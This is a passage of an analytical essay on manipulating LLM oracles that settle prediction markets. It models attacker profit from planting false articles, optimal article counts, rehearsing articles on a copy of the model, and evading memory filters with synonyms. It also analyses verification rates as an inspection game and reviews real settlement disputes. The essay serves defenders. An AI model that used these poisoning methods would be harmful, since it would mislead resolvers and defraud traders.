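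The attacker may not be able to buy 100,000 tokens at $0.03. Each purchase needs someone willing to hold a "yes" token at about $0.97 for a possible gain of three cents, and there may be few such people. As the attacker buys, the cheapest offers run out and the price rises. *A failed attempt at market manipulation* (Sethi, 2024) analyses a case in which contracts started the day at about three cents. One trader accumulated around 140,000 at an average of eight cents, and the price went above 20 cents. Large markets can also lack liquidity. The Block's *Polymarket claims no evidence of market manipulation in US election bets* (2024) reports that one bettor's orders moved the price heavily against the bettor, and that analysts at the data firm Kaiko thought the market was illiquid.

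Suppose the price starts at three cents and rises by one cent for every 5,000 tokens the attacker buys (an invented figure). The attacker then pays an average of 13 cents per token for 100,000 tokens, which raises the break-even s with one article from 4% to 14%.

The attacker can do better by buying fewer tokens. It is best to stop when the next token costs s, because any token above that price loses money on average. If s is 20%, the attacker stops at 85,000 tokens and expects to make about $6,200 after paying for the article. If s is 5%, the attacker stops at 10,000 tokens and expects to lose $900. In this market, no position is profitable unless s is above roughly 9%.

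Price movements can also expose the attacker. But while "no" tokens cost only three cents, a false "no" would fail the 85% price check that UMA's bot applies. To pass the check, an attacker would have to push the price above 15 cents and hold it there while better-informed traders sold.

Position limits cap G directly. Sethi, quoted in *Prediction Markets in a Polarized Society* (2021), mentions a limit of $850 per contract in one election market. If such a limit counts the money a trader spends, it still lets them buy more than 28,000 tokens at three cents each, for a payout of over $28,000. Sethi adds that dozens of other contracts in effect covered the same outcome. One planted article could affect all of them, so G should be totalled across every contract that the same falsehood would settle.

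An auditor estimating G from public data should also use open interest instead of trading volume, which counts a token each time it changes hands. Open interest counts the positions that exist at one moment and limits what a false settlement can redistribute. Liu and colleagues use it to estimate the potential gain in the settlement system they propose.

### How many articles to plant

More articles raise both s and c. If each article costs a, the attacker chooses the number of articles k that maximizes s(k)G − ka. The price of the tokens doesn't affect this choice as long as the attacker buys the same number of tokens whatever k is, so the table omits it. The table uses the flip rates that Lu and Zhang measured for their simplest forecaster as s, and assumes each article costs $1,000.

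| Planted articles | Flip rate | Expected profit, G = $20,000 | Expected profit, G = $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | $10,200 | $55,000 |
| 3 | 70% | $11,000 | $67,000 |
| 5 | 74% | $9,800 | $69,000 |
| 10 | 89% | $7,800 | $79,000 |

The best of these options is three articles when G is $20,000 and ten when G is $100,000. Going from one to three becomes worthwhile once G passes about $14,300, and going from three to ten once G passes about $36,800. Five is never the best choice, but this is probably due to chance, because the flip rates for three and five articles are within sampling error of each other.

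Lu and Zhang describe the returns as roughly logarithmic. A curve fitted to their four points gives s ≈ 0.55 + 0.14 ln k, which makes the most profitable number of articles about 0.14G/a. That is three articles when G is $20,000 and 14 when G is $100,000, although Lu and Zhang did not test as many as 14. The most profitable number roughly doubles if the attacker has twice as much at stake or if articles cost half as much.

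The $1,000 per article is the least reliable number here. Lu and Zhang used a small open model to write their articles for next to nothing, so an attacker would spend nearly all of the money on getting articles published and indexed. In a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, Hall expects planting stories to be expensive in major outlets and potentially feasible in smaller ones. Unless the contract's rules restrict the sources, the attacker has little reason to pay for a major outlet, since the publisher's name made no difference to Lu and Zhang's forecasters. At $10 an article, planting ten would be the best choice even for G = $20,000.

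Imperfect indexing, by contrast, raises the attacker's costs. Lu and Zhang note that on the real web, some articles would appear late or never reach the crawler. If only half arrive in time, each indexed article costs about $2,000. For G = $20,000, one indexed article then has a higher expected profit than three, roughly $9,200 against $8,000.

The number of articles worth planting also depends on whether they differ. On Zhang and Stadie's figures, an attacker who can only reword one article should usually plant just one. With four articles that cover the event in different ways, the three extra ones would pay for themselves at $1,000 each once G exceeded about $19,000, if the increase in that small test is real.

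### A flipped forecast is not an accepted settlement

These estimates all overstate the profit from attacking a contract like the one on rain, because they apply forecasters' flip rates to a resolver. The flip rates also come from attacks that pushed the model towards "yes", while the attacker here wants "no". When Lu and Zhang planted five articles arguing for "no", 62% of opposing forecasts flipped, compared with 74% for "yes".

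Even when the model gives the wrong answer, someone or something has to submit it, and it has to survive any automatic checks and the period for objections. No published experiment has measured the whole chain, so an operator has to estimate each step separately. The operator can judge how much the later steps matter by calculating how often a flip must end in a false payout for the attack to break even. With a flip rate of 56% and a break-even s of 4%, one flip in 14 must do so, which leaves the attacker a lot of room for failure. If buying drives the average token price to 13 cents, the attacker has much less room, because about one flip in four must end in a false payout.

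### A false entry on a map

Real incidents partly test this reasoning, although none of the three best documented involved a language model as judge. In November 2025, Polymarket traders were betting on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a city in eastern Ukraine, by the middle of the month. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the map that Polymarket used to settle the question briefly showed a Russian advance that had not happened. The advance disappeared after the contract paid out. investingLive's *Event markets are begging to be gamed* (2025) puts the amount wagered at $1.3 million.

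The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that someone made an unauthorised edit to the think tank's map and that staff removed it before the next day's work began. The statement doesn't mention betting, and it dates the edit to the night of November 15–16, Washington time. But 404 Media reports that the false advance was on the map by 10:48 UTC on November 15, early that morning in Washington. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, says a member of the institute's staff apparently made the change. The edit is well established, but its timing and any connection to a particular trader are less certain.

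This deception altered the source. The edit cost almost nothing for someone who already had access to the map, and s was close to 100% because the rules made the map decisive. The rules of a sister market, Polymarket's *Will Russia capture all of Myrnohrad by November 30?*, named the same map as the primary source and allowed a second map only if the first was unavailable. Under those rules, once Russia had captured the city, any later loss of control would not count. That rule makes sense in a war where territory changes hands, but it could let a false entry settle a contract even if someone corrects the entry hours later. A language model following such rules would probably have settled the market the same way.

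### A disputed vote

The second incident involved a Polymarket bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April 2025. Malwa (2025) reports in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* that the price of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25 without any official agreement. According to Liu and colleagues' reconstruction, somebody proposed "yes" too early, somebody else challenged it, and UMA's token holders still voted for it. Polymarket acknowledged that the market had settled too soon but refused refunds.

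Suspicion fell on a large holder of UMA tokens. CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) identifies a wallet that voted "yes" with about 1.3 million tokens. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* relays a different claim, that one holder cast five million tokens from three wallets, about 25% of the votes. Since 25% is not a majority, other holders presumably voted "yes" as well. UMA's supporters denied any attack and said the oracle had worked as intended. If it was an attack, it worked by capturing the vote, since everyone who took part had access to the public evidence that no deal existed.

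The market had about $7 million in trading volume, but CoinDesk found that its biggest winner made only about $55,000. Acquiring 1.3 million UMA tokens would have cost more than $2 million. If that whole sum counted towards c, the attack would have made no financial sense even with s at 100%.

The cost was any fall in the tokens' value plus the cost of tying up the money, rather than the tokens' full value, because the wallet's owner began accumulating them over a year earlier and could still sell them afterwards. A fall of less than 3% would have wiped out $55,000. The biggest winner's profit is also an uncertain guide to G, because one person can hold positions in several accounts and nobody has shown that the voter was the winner.

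### A price that traders tried to move

On September 6, 2024, traders tried to make Kamala Harris the apparent favourite in the US presidential election for a few hours. They wanted to profit from a side market that paid $1 per contract if she led Donald Trump on Polymarket for most of the three hours from noon. Protos, in *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?*, points out that the side market used the main market's price as its oracle, so traders could win the side bet without predicting the election correctly. The traders bought Harris and sold Trump in the main market, and according to Sethi one of them wagered about $2.5 million.

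The attempt failed. If it had succeeded, the trader with 140,000 side contracts would have gained about $130,000 on them, minus any losses on the main-market trades. Those losses would have been small compared with the sums wagered, because the traders could resell most of what they had bought. Sethi estimates they lost a few thousand dollars in all. Even if the whole operation had cost $20,000, the break-even s would have been only about 14%.

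*Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, gives much larger figures for the same episode, about $7 million spent for a possible $1.5 million. Sethi's account lists the individual purchases and is more reliable. The post proposes replacing the market price in such side contracts with a probability from a language model. It argues that if the model averages n independent sources with equal weight, corrupting one of them can move the result by at most 1/n. The arithmetic is correct, but most explanations in Zhang and Stadie's tests relied on the invented event, which suggests that the planted article had far more than an equal share of the weight. Under the proposal, an attacker could publish articles instead of having to trade millions of dollars.

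### What happened in 2026

By early December 2026, there were no public reports of anyone defrauding an LLM oracle. This is weak evidence that the attacks don't work, because few such oracles had held real money for long (Delphi opened only in April), and a successful attack on an answer that nobody checked might never be noticed. Columbia Journalism Review found invented news items on Polymarket, but they had no known attacker and weren't used to settle any market.

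The closest thing to a public test of planted information came in August 2026, when a fictitious company released fake polls on the Los Angeles mayor's race and on elections in Wisconsin and Nevada. According to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026), several news organisations reported the numbers as real, and the mayor, Karen Bass, shared a poll favourable to her. The 21-year-old who invented the polls called them a "short-term social experiment" and denied placing any bets. Kalshi found no bets by the creator on those races, and Polymarket apparently had no account in the creator's name.

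Kalshi says its markets barely reacted, and argues that traders filter out misinformation because they lose money when they act on it. A language model that settles a contract has no money at stake. It might also have found several genuine news outlets repeating the same false poll, and coverage by all of them would have cost the attacker no more than coverage by one.

Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) describes a campaign in March to pressure a Times of Israel correspondent whose report of a missile landing was preventing a payout. Traders had wagered more than $14 million on the market. One man threatened the correspondent over a $900,000 loss, another bettor offered a fellow journalist a share of the winnings for getting the report changed, and somebody circulated a fake screenshot in which the correspondent seemed to agree. The correspondent did not change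 the report. Bribery and coercion are other ways to raise s in the formula, and with $900,000 at stake an attacker could afford to spend far more than the price of a few articles.

### Gains outside the market

An operator who estimates G from open positions assumes that the attacker's reward is in the same market. In the 2024 attempt, it was in a side market. Judging by the main market alone, the traders would have seemed willing to overpay for Harris, and the reason was visible only from the side market. The same could happen with an insurance policy, a loan or a company's shares if their value depends on the oracle's answer. G then has to include all the attacker's gains elsewhere, most of which the operator can't see.

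The value of an attack is even harder to estimate when the motive is political. In *Election prediction markets* (2024), Sethi distinguishes an attempt at manipulation for financial gain from another that seemed intended to keep up optimism about a candidate. The second can make sense because a candidate who looks likely to lose may attract less money, fewer volunteers and fewer votes, as Sethi explains elsewhere. The 2012 US election may be an example. *Why prediction markets are bad at predicting who'll be president* (Piper, 2020) reports that a single bettor spent millions of dollars inflating Mitt Romney's price.

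For such an attacker, a misleading forecast that circulates for a day before an election might be enough, even if the question later settles correctly. Whether a market price can be held that long is disputed. Kalshi says that when a trader bet more than a million dollars on Spencer Pratt, a Republican candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, the odds moved for only nine seconds. But that figure comes from Kalshi's own study of a single market, and such a quick recovery depends on other traders being ready to bet the opposite way. A language model's forecast has no traders to correct it unless a market is attached, so a false article can keep affecting the forecast until somebody removes the article or better evidence arrives.

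When G is unknown, an operator can still calculate the smallest reward that would make an attack worthwhile, which is c/s. If one article costs $1,000 and has a 20% chance of producing the answer the attacker wants, that reward is $5,000. The operator then needs to know only whether anyone stands to gain more than that, not who they are. If a forecast guides a ministry's spending, some company almost certainly stands to gain more than $5,000 by influencing it.

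## Deciding how often to verify an answer

Verifying an answer costs v, and most answers have no attacker behind them. An operator would therefore like to check only the answers under attack, while an attacker would like to attack only the answers that nobody checks. Game theorists call this an inspection game and have used it to study arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir's *Inspection games* (2002) is the standard survey. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that whatever fixed choices the two sides make, one of them would rather have chosen differently. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, so some inspections and some violations always occur.

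No published model seems to apply this game to planted information in an LLM oracle. The formulas below apply the standard game to that problem, and nobody has tested them against real attacks. The closest published model covers blockchain validators, and its results match these formulas where the two overlap.

### What verification does to the attacker's profit

Suppose the defender verifies a share q of answers, and verification catches an attack with probability d. An attack then escapes with probability 1 − qd, and if it does, it pays G with probability s. The attacker has already spent c and also loses F if verification catches the attack:

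expected profit = s(1 − qd)G − c − qdF

Setting the profit to zero gives the deterring rate, above which an attack loses money on average:

q* = (sG − c) ÷ (d(sG + F))

In the rain contract, G was $100,000 and c was $4,000. If s is 0.5 and d is 0.9, the attacker expects to make $46,000 without verification. With no penalty, q* is 46,000 ÷ 45,000, or about 1.02. The rate can't exceed 1, so an operator who verified every answer would still leave the attacker an average profit of $1,000. The check misses one attack in ten and half of those succeed, so the attacker spends $4,000 for a 5% chance of $100,000, which is worth $5,000 on average.

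With a penalty of $20,000, q* falls to about 0.73. Deterrence in this example requires a penalty of at least about $1,100, and at that level the operator has to verify every answer. Losing a bond of $750, the typical amount on Polymarket, would not quite be enough. More accurate verification also helps. If d were above 92%, verifying every answer would deter the attacker without any penalty.

The formula assumes that the attacker incurs the penalty F whenever verification uncovers the planted material, even if the material didn't fool the model. A verifier who checks only whether the answer is right would never notice a failed attempt. The attacker would then risk the penalty only when the attack worked, and q* would rise from 73% to 85%.

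### Why the attack rate depends on the defender's costs

The defender also has a break-even point. If attackers target a share p of answers, leaving an answer unverified costs the defender psL on average. Verifying it reduces that loss to ps(1 − d)L but adds v. The two options cost the same when

p = v ÷ (dsL)

If L is $100,000 and v is $50, p is about one answer in 900. Above that rate, the defender would do better to verify every answer, and most attacks would then lose money. Below it, the defender would save money by not verifying at all, and attacks would become profitable again. In equilibrium, the attack rate depends on the defender's cost of verifying, not on the attacker's payoffs. That rate could come from a single attacker who acts at random or from many potential attackers, of whom a few act.

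In this version of the game, a higher penalty therefore lets the defender verify less often but doesn't reduce the number of attacks. Cheaper verification does reduce them. If v were $25, the equilibrium attack rate would be one in 1,800.

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, found the same pattern in optimistic rollups, which process transactions outside the main blockchain and post results that stand unless somebody challenges them. In their model, one party makes a claim and another decides whether to pay to check it. They assume that a false claim succeeds if and only if nobody checks it. The formula for q* above reduces to theirs, G ÷ (G + F), when s and d are 1 and c is zero. Their attack rate, v ÷ (L + F), is slightly different because the checker also collects the cheat's deposit. A larger deposit, and so a larger reward for the checker, leads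 to less checking, which they call counterintuitive. This happens because false claims become rarer, so a checker is less likely to earn the reward.

The $50 is an assumption too. Liu and colleagues simulated the rewards needed to bring enough voters into disputed markets. For 99% of the markets their protocol could secure, the reward was at most about $20 if verification was cheap, at most about $120 in their baseline, and under $500 if verification was expensive. These rewards are for a group of voters settling a dispute, so a routine check by one person might cost less.

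The calculation also depends on whose loss L measures. If traders bear most of the damage and the operator loses only $100 from a false settlement, verification saves the operator at most $45 per answer, even when every answer is under attack. At $50 a check, the operator would never verify. In *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, Landis (2023) reached a similar result for rollup validators, who would rather risk a small penalty than pay to look for errors.

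### Committing to a rate in advance

So far, we have assumed that neither side knows the other's choice. In that equilibrium, the defender's expected cost is v/d, or about $56 per answer, whether or not the defender verifies. If the defender instead announces a verification rate of 73% or slightly more, and attackers believe it, attacking is no longer profitable. Nobody attacks, so the defender pays only for the checks, about $37 per answer (0.73 × $50).

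In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy first and the other responds. Von Stengel (2014) proves in *Recursive Inspection Games* that, under fairly general conditions, an inspector does better by committing, and credits the idea to a 1966 paper by Michael Maschler. The inspection rate is the same with or without commitment. The inspector gains because the other side, which would otherwise break the rules some of the time, has no reason to once the inspector has committed.

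Commitment saves more when the penalty is larger. If F were $100,000, verifying 34% of answers would deter the attacker, and the committed defender would pay $17 per answer, while a defender who could not commit would still pay $56. With no penalty, commitment wouldn't help. The attacker would always attack, and the defender would verify every answer, paying $50 per check and losing another $5,000 per answer to the attacks that got through.

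The commitment is harder to keep than to announce, because once it deters attacks, verification finds nothing and the operator saves $50 with each check it secretly skips. If attackers suspect this, the game goes back to the $56 version. Von Stengel describes an inspector who uses a "roulette wheel" with a probability that others can verify. An oracle operator could similarly use a public random number to choose which answers to verify, then publish a record of each check. The number has to be drawn after the attacker has bought tokens and planted articles. Otherwise the attacker could wait for the draw and attack only the 27% of answers left unverified.

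Both costs also assume that every contract has somebody ready to attack it if the odds are good, but many contracts probably don't. If fewer than about one in 1,370 has a potential attacker, the expected loss from never verifying is below $37 per answer, and verifying often enough to deter attacks costs more than the attacks would. Nobody has measured this share for any oracle, and it probably varies a great deal between, say, contracts on a football score and contracts on the wording of a ceasefire.

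### Setting the rate when G is unknown

An operator rarely knows how much an attacker stands to gain, as the side bets and political motives in past cases show. The table gives the deterring rate for several values of G, with s, d, v and F as before. It still assumes that a losing token costs three cents and an article costs $1,000, and that the attacker's buying doesn't raise the token's price.

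| Attacker's payout, G | Money spent beforehand, c | Deterring rate, q* | Verification cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $1,060 | None needed | $0 |
| $20,000 | $1,600 | 31% | $16 |
| $100,000 | $4,000 | 73% | $37 |
| $200,000 | $7,000 | 86% | $43 |
| $950,000 | $29,500 | 100% | $50 |

Attacks worth less than about $2,100 lose money even if the operator never verifies an answer. Above $950,000, even verifying every answer would not make an attack unprofitable, so the operator needs a larger penalty or a more accurate check. Using one verification rate for all contracts would therefore waste money on the small ones and leave the largest open to profitable attacks.

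Underestimating G is much more expensive than overestimating it. Suppose an operator assumes that G is $100,000 and verifies 73% of answers, but the true figure is $200,000. The attacker can then expect a profit of about $14,000 and will attack. If L is also $200,000, each attack costs the defender an average of about $34,000. Verifying 86% of answers would have cost about $6.50 more per answer. An operator who is unsure of G should set the rate for the largest plausible payout, including gains outside the market.

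### Verification that misses attacks

The verification rate needed to deter an attacker depends heavily on d, which the operator may also not know. With a $20,000 penalty and G at $100,000, even verifying every answer won't deter the attacker unless d is at least 66%. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) describes a corresponding outcome for attacks on training data. In its model, if an attack is still profitable against a defended system, and the defence reduces the damage by more than it costs, the attacker attacks and the defender defends every time.

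A verifier's d can easily fall below 66%. If the verifier runs the same model again with the same search, it will probably retrieve the same planted article and give the same false answer. It might catch a random error, but against a planted article d would be close to zero. The verifier needs evidence that the attacker could not influence. For the rain contract, opening the weather record directly is a far better check, provided that nobody has tampered with it.

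*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) analyses a related problem in which advisers are paid according to an AI evaluation that their reports can influence. If an independent reference decides the payment in a random share of cases, each adviser's influence over the payment falls in proportion to that share. Paying more for good advice doesn't have the same effect, because it also increases the reward for swaying the evaluator. An oracle operator faces the same limit, since higher fees for submitting answers wouldn't stop an attacker from writing to the evidence base.

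Attacks may also differ in how visible they are. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) simulates a network of AI agents in which audits return uncertain signals and an attack on a more valuable goal is easier to detect. Something similar could be true of prediction markets, because many losers would look into a false settlement worth $1 million. That would raise d for the largest contracts, which need the most verification according to the table. But the losers have to act before the payout, and under Polymarket's rules they may have only two hours.

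False alarms add to the cost. If verification wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers and correcting each mistake costs $1,000, each check effectively costs $70 and the committed defender pays $51 per answer. Asking a model to spot fabricated passages would cause far more false alarms, since Zhang and Stadie's models also flagged almost half of the genuine passages.

### Keeping verifiers at work

An oracle settles many contracts, and both the operator and attackers can learn from earlier ones. At the equilibrium attack rate of one in 900, an operator who settles 100 contracts a month would detect an attack about every nine months, even if verification caught them all. A year without a detected attack could mean that deterrence is working or that attacks are going unnoticed. If the operator responds by verifying less, the next attack becomes more profitable.

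Human or automated verifiers who are paid only for catching attacks face what blockchain researchers call the verifier's dilemma. They have no reason to check honest work, but people stop being honest when nobody checks. *opML* (2024), a design for running machine-learning models on behalf of blockchains, addresses this with an "attention challenge". Some validators must respond before the result becomes public, and each can find out whether it has been selected only by doing the computation. Selected validators who don't respond lose money. This would ensure that somebody re-ran the oracle's model, but verifiers of an oracle would have to prove that they had looked for independent evidence, which is much harder to test automatically.

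Mamageishvili and Felten mention another remedy, in which the system's operator deliberately submits enough false answers to make checking always profitable. Suppose the operator offers verifiers $1,000 for each false answer they find. If a check costs $50 and catches a false answer 90% of the time, verifiers would break even when about 5.6% of answers were false. The operator could withdraw any planted answers that nobody had caught before they settled. These tests would also let the operator estimate d, the chance that a check catches a false answer, because real attacks are too rare to measure it. The planted answers would have to resemble competent attacks, though, or the estimate would be too high.

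Adding verifiers doesn't necessarily help. In Mamageishvili and Felten's model, the chance that at least one verifier checks a claim stays the same however many there are, because each relies on the others. With the realistic values in their example, a single verifier would check 99.9% of claims, while each of 12 would check only 44%, and the rate of false claims would be nearly four times as high with 12 as with one. UMA lets anybody dispute an answer, so similar reasoning may apply there. More than half of the disputes in Liu and colleagues' data were routine challenges to answers proposed too early.

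If an operator has a fixed quota of checks and an attacker can see each one happen, the attacker can wait until they run out. Von Stengel showed that when an inspector in this position commits to the best random schedule, the opponent obeys the rules until no inspections remain and then breaks them freely. Suppose an operator has three checks for ten contracts, an attacker wants one false settlement, every check detects a false settlement, and the penalty for being caught equals the reward for succeeding. By von Stengel's formulas, the attacker gets an unguarded contract about 48% of the time. Giving every contract its own 50% chance of verification would deter the attacker throughout, but it would use five checks on average. An operator limited to three would do better to leave out contracts that are too small to attack than to stop checking when the monthly quota is gone.

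### Attackers who mislead a defender that learns

Some operators may decide where to verify by studying past attacks. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how an attacker can exploit this. In its example, one guard protects two targets. The defender loses one unit from a successful attack on either target, but the attacker gains three from target A and one from target B. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A three-quarters of the time, which gives the attacker an expected gain of 0.75 and the defender an expected loss of 0.25.

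Suppose the attacker behaves as if both targets were worth one. The defender learns to divide the guard's time equally, and the attacker keeps attacking A. The attacker's gain doubles to 1.5 and the defender's loss doubles to 0.5. Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker can always do best by leading the defender to a maximin strategy, which is safest against the worst possible opponent. The defender could have worked out that strategy without studying the attacker, so the learning was useless.

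An attacker could try this on an oracle by planting clumsy articles about minor contracts, so that the operator moves verification away from a large one. The losses on the minor contracts would be part of c. Gan and colleagues suggest that the defender commit in advance to how it will respond to what it learns. In the example, a defender who has learned to divide the guard equally could protect B 49% of the time instead of 50%. An attacker keeping up the pretence would then have to attack B and would gain only about 0.5, which is less than it would gain by being honest.

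This analysis leaves out the cost of the learning period and assumes that the attacker keeps up the pretence indefinitely. Someone attacking a prediction market might need to deceive the operator only until one very large contract settled. It is safer to base verification rates on the money at stake, because that is harder to fake than a history of attacks, and to use past attacks only to raise those rates.

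### Publishing or concealing the oracle's design

Before they bet, traders want to know how an oracle will decide. In the essay for a16z crypto discussed earlier, Andrew Hall proposes that whoever creates a contract should choose the model, the prompt and the permitted sources before trading begins and record them on a blockchain. Traders could then inspect the whole procedure, and nobody could change it later. Hall argues that the model needn't be perfect as long as it is predictable, because traders can allow for its known weaknesses in the price.

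An investment firm that has a stake in this industry and backs Gensyn published the essay, which ForkLog dates to January 22, 2026. Hall, a Stanford professor, works with the firm's research lab and advises technology companies and blockchain protocols. These ties don't make the argument wrong. Hall acknowledges that attackers might plant stories in the named sources, but the essay gives little attention to what an attacker could do with the published design.

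An attacker who has the model and the prompt can test draft articles on a private copy, publish only the ones that work, and abandon the attack before buying any tokens if none do. Suppose this rehearsal raises s from 0.5 to 0.9 in the rain example. The deterring rate then rises from 73% to 87%, and the committed defender's cost rises from $37 to $43 per answer, which is a modest price for transparency. Rehearsal is much more serious for an operator who relies on the model's resistance and hardly verifies anything, because the attacker's expected profit rises from $46,000 to $86,000.

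Keeping the model secret would not prevent most of this, since the attacks in both forecasting studies worked without knowledge of the model. The 0.9 is a guess, because no experiment has compared rehearsed and unrehearsed attacks on the same oracle.

Gensyn argues more formally for fixing the design. If the model's answer doesn't depend on who has bet what, it argues, token holders should need a large majority to overturn it. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95% of the votes. Gensyn measures vulnerability by combining the chance of an error with the share of votes an attacker would not need. At this threshold, vulnerability is just under 5%, compared with 50% for a system in which the first answer can be manipulated.

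Planted articles undermine the assumption behind these figures, which is that the model's answer doesn't depend on the betting. Even if the model's weights are fixed, someone with a large bet can change what it reads. If planted articles raise the error rate on a particular contract to 50% while the threshold stays at 95%, the same formula gives a vulnerability of 47.5%. The attacker would need only a little over 5% of the votes to stop everyone else from correcting the false answer. Gensyn says it will deal with manipulated sources in later work. It also concedes that an oracle is cheap to attack if its errors follow a pattern that attackers can learn. Attackers can learn such a pattern by rehearsing.

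Publishing the design doesn't always let traders check the result either, because they can't reproduce a hosted model's answer exactly. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* notes that a losing trader might re-run the model and get the opposite result. The article recommends systems that reproduce every answer exactly, such as EigenAI, whose developer reports that outputs matched in all 10,000 test runs. Exact reproduction would make disputes easier to settle, but it would also make rehearsal more reliable, since an attacker who could predict the retrieved evidence would know the answer before spending anything.

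Concealment has some theoretical support. In *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026), a defender who misleads an attacker about the system's weakest points lowers the attacker's expected gain. A prediction market would have trouble using this result, because false information about how the oracle works would also mislead honest traders. Secrets may not last either, because an attacker can learn a good deal about a concealed oracle by watching how it settles many small contracts.

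Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, therefore recommend designing audits of AI systems as if the attacker could observe the audit policy. They say that full observation is unrealistic, but that a policy that survives it should also survive partial leaks. They add that audits must be random, because attackers can exploit even slight regularities.

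*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) makes the same conservative assumption about AI agents that save text in a long-term memory and retrieve it later. The defender commits to a filter that rejects new entries unusually similar to users' past questions, and the attacker knows its exact settings. Gowda proves that small, gradual changes that make an entry less suspicious also make the agent less likely to retrieve it. In the experiments, though, replacing words with synonyms evaded the filter with almost no loss of retrieval. The model also measures successful attacks and false alarms rather than money, so it can't show when an attack is profitable. The filter might also work poorly for an oracle, because genuine reports about a contract's subject resemble its question too.

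Hall's case for publishing the rules, the model and the sources is persuasive for contracts that settle money, provided that the operator assumes attackers will rehearse and sets s accordingly. The verification rate should be public too, because it deters only those who know about it. The operator needs to keep secret only which answers it will verify, and can publish even that once the attacker's money is committed. But if the operator can't afford a rate high enough to deter attackers, announcing the rate it can afford, say 10%, would show attackers that the odds favour them.

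## When several manipulators compete over the same answers

The calculations so far assume one attacker and one defender. A contract worth attacking may attract several attackers, whose articles compete for the few passages the model reads. The attackers might cancel each other out or drive up each other's costs. They might also fill the search results with so much false material that nobody gets a useful answer. How much this competition helps the defender depends on which answers the attackers want.

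### A game in which rivals may hold back

Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models two sellers who rely on an LLM search engine to recommend their products. The products are interchangeable, and total sales in each period are worth 1. In every period, each seller decides whether to manipulate the engine's ranking, then learns what the other did. The company that runs the engine makes no choices.

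An attack costs c per period, now measured as a share of total sales, and succeeds with probability s. A seller whose attack is the only one to succeed takes the whole market. If both attacks succeed, the engine's answers get worse, so people use it less and the sellers split a market that has shrunk from 1 to β. The last column of the table uses s = 0.5, c = 0.1 and β = 0.4.

| Who attacks | A seller's payoff per period | Example |
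|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| Only this seller | (1 + s)/2 − c | 0.650 |
| Only the rival | (1 − s)/2 | 0.250 |
| Both | βs²/2 + s(1 − s) + (1 − s)²/2 − c | 0.325 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A seller earns more in that period by attacking, whatever the rival does, but both earn less when both attack than when neither does.

Repetition can change the outcome. Suppose each seller holds back until the other attacks, and from then on attacks in every period. Suppose also that a seller values next period's income at δ times this period's, where δ, the discount factor, is close to 1 for a patient seller. Breaking the truce gains s/2 − c once, then loses c + (1 − β)s²/2 in every later period. A loss of 1 in every later period is equivalent to a loss of δ/(1 − δ) now, so restraint lasts if

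s/2 − c ≤ [δ ÷ (1 − δ)] × [c + (1 − β)s²/2]

which rearranges to Hu's condition:

δ ≥ (s − 2c) ÷ (s + (1 − β)s²)

In the example, a seller who breaks the truce gains 0.15 once and loses 0.175 in each later period. Restraint lasts if δ is at least 0.3 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.46. The threshold rises to 0.60 if the rival retaliates once and then forgives, and to 0.67 if punishment is permanent but the attacker pays c only once, for example to build a network of websites it can reuse. When the sellers differ, restraint depends on the one with the most to gain from attacking, perhaps because its attacks are cheaper or more effective, or because it is less patient.

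A trader with one large position in one contract has no gains from later periods to lose, so δ is zero. Such a trader will hold back only if c is at least s/2, in which case attacking would be unprofitable anyway. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked, and planted articles are usually anonymous. A truce is therefore more plausible between companies that compete for recommendations year after year than between traders on a prediction market.

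### When a partial defence invites attacks

Hu finds that making attacks less successful can, under some conditions, end a truce. If weaker attacks are also cheaper, with c = 0.1s and β still 0.4, the condition for restraint becomes δ ≥ 0.8 ÷ (1 + 0.6s). The threshold is 0.52 at s = 0.9 and 0.62 at s = 0.5, so two sellers with a δ of 0.6 would hold back in the first case and attack in the second. The defence reduces the temptation to attack in proportion to s, but the punishment shrinks faster because the damage from two successful attacks falls with s².

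Even a very strong defence may not restore the truce. As s approaches zero in this example, the threshold rises to 0.8, so sellers with a δ of 0.6 would still attack, though they would gain very little. Hu also identifies "futile defense regions", where a defence caps s above the level attackers would choose anyway. With a δ of 0.6, the most profitable s is about 0.28, so lowering the cap from 90% to 50% would change nothing.

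A defence can't both encourage attacks and be futile against the same sellers. It can encourage attacks only if sellers have to accept the success rate it leaves them. If they can choose a weaker attack, they would have been attacking at a 28% success rate before the defence, and lowering the maximum success rate can't make attacking more attractive.

The first result also depends heavily on attacks becoming cheaper as they become weaker. A filter can make a planted article less likely to work, but publishing the article still costs the same. With c fixed at 0.1, cutting s from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.51 to 0.46, and attacks become unprofitable once s is below 0.2. Hu's results come from formulas and plotted curves, not experiments. For an operator facing a single attacker, lowering s always reduces the attacker's profit, so these results are a poor reason to do without a filter.

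Hu also extends the model to many sellers and concludes that a truce becomes easier to sustain once many are attacking. This conclusion is unreliable because the formula assigns the whole market to every attacker whenever exactly one of them succeeds.

### Preference manipulation attacks

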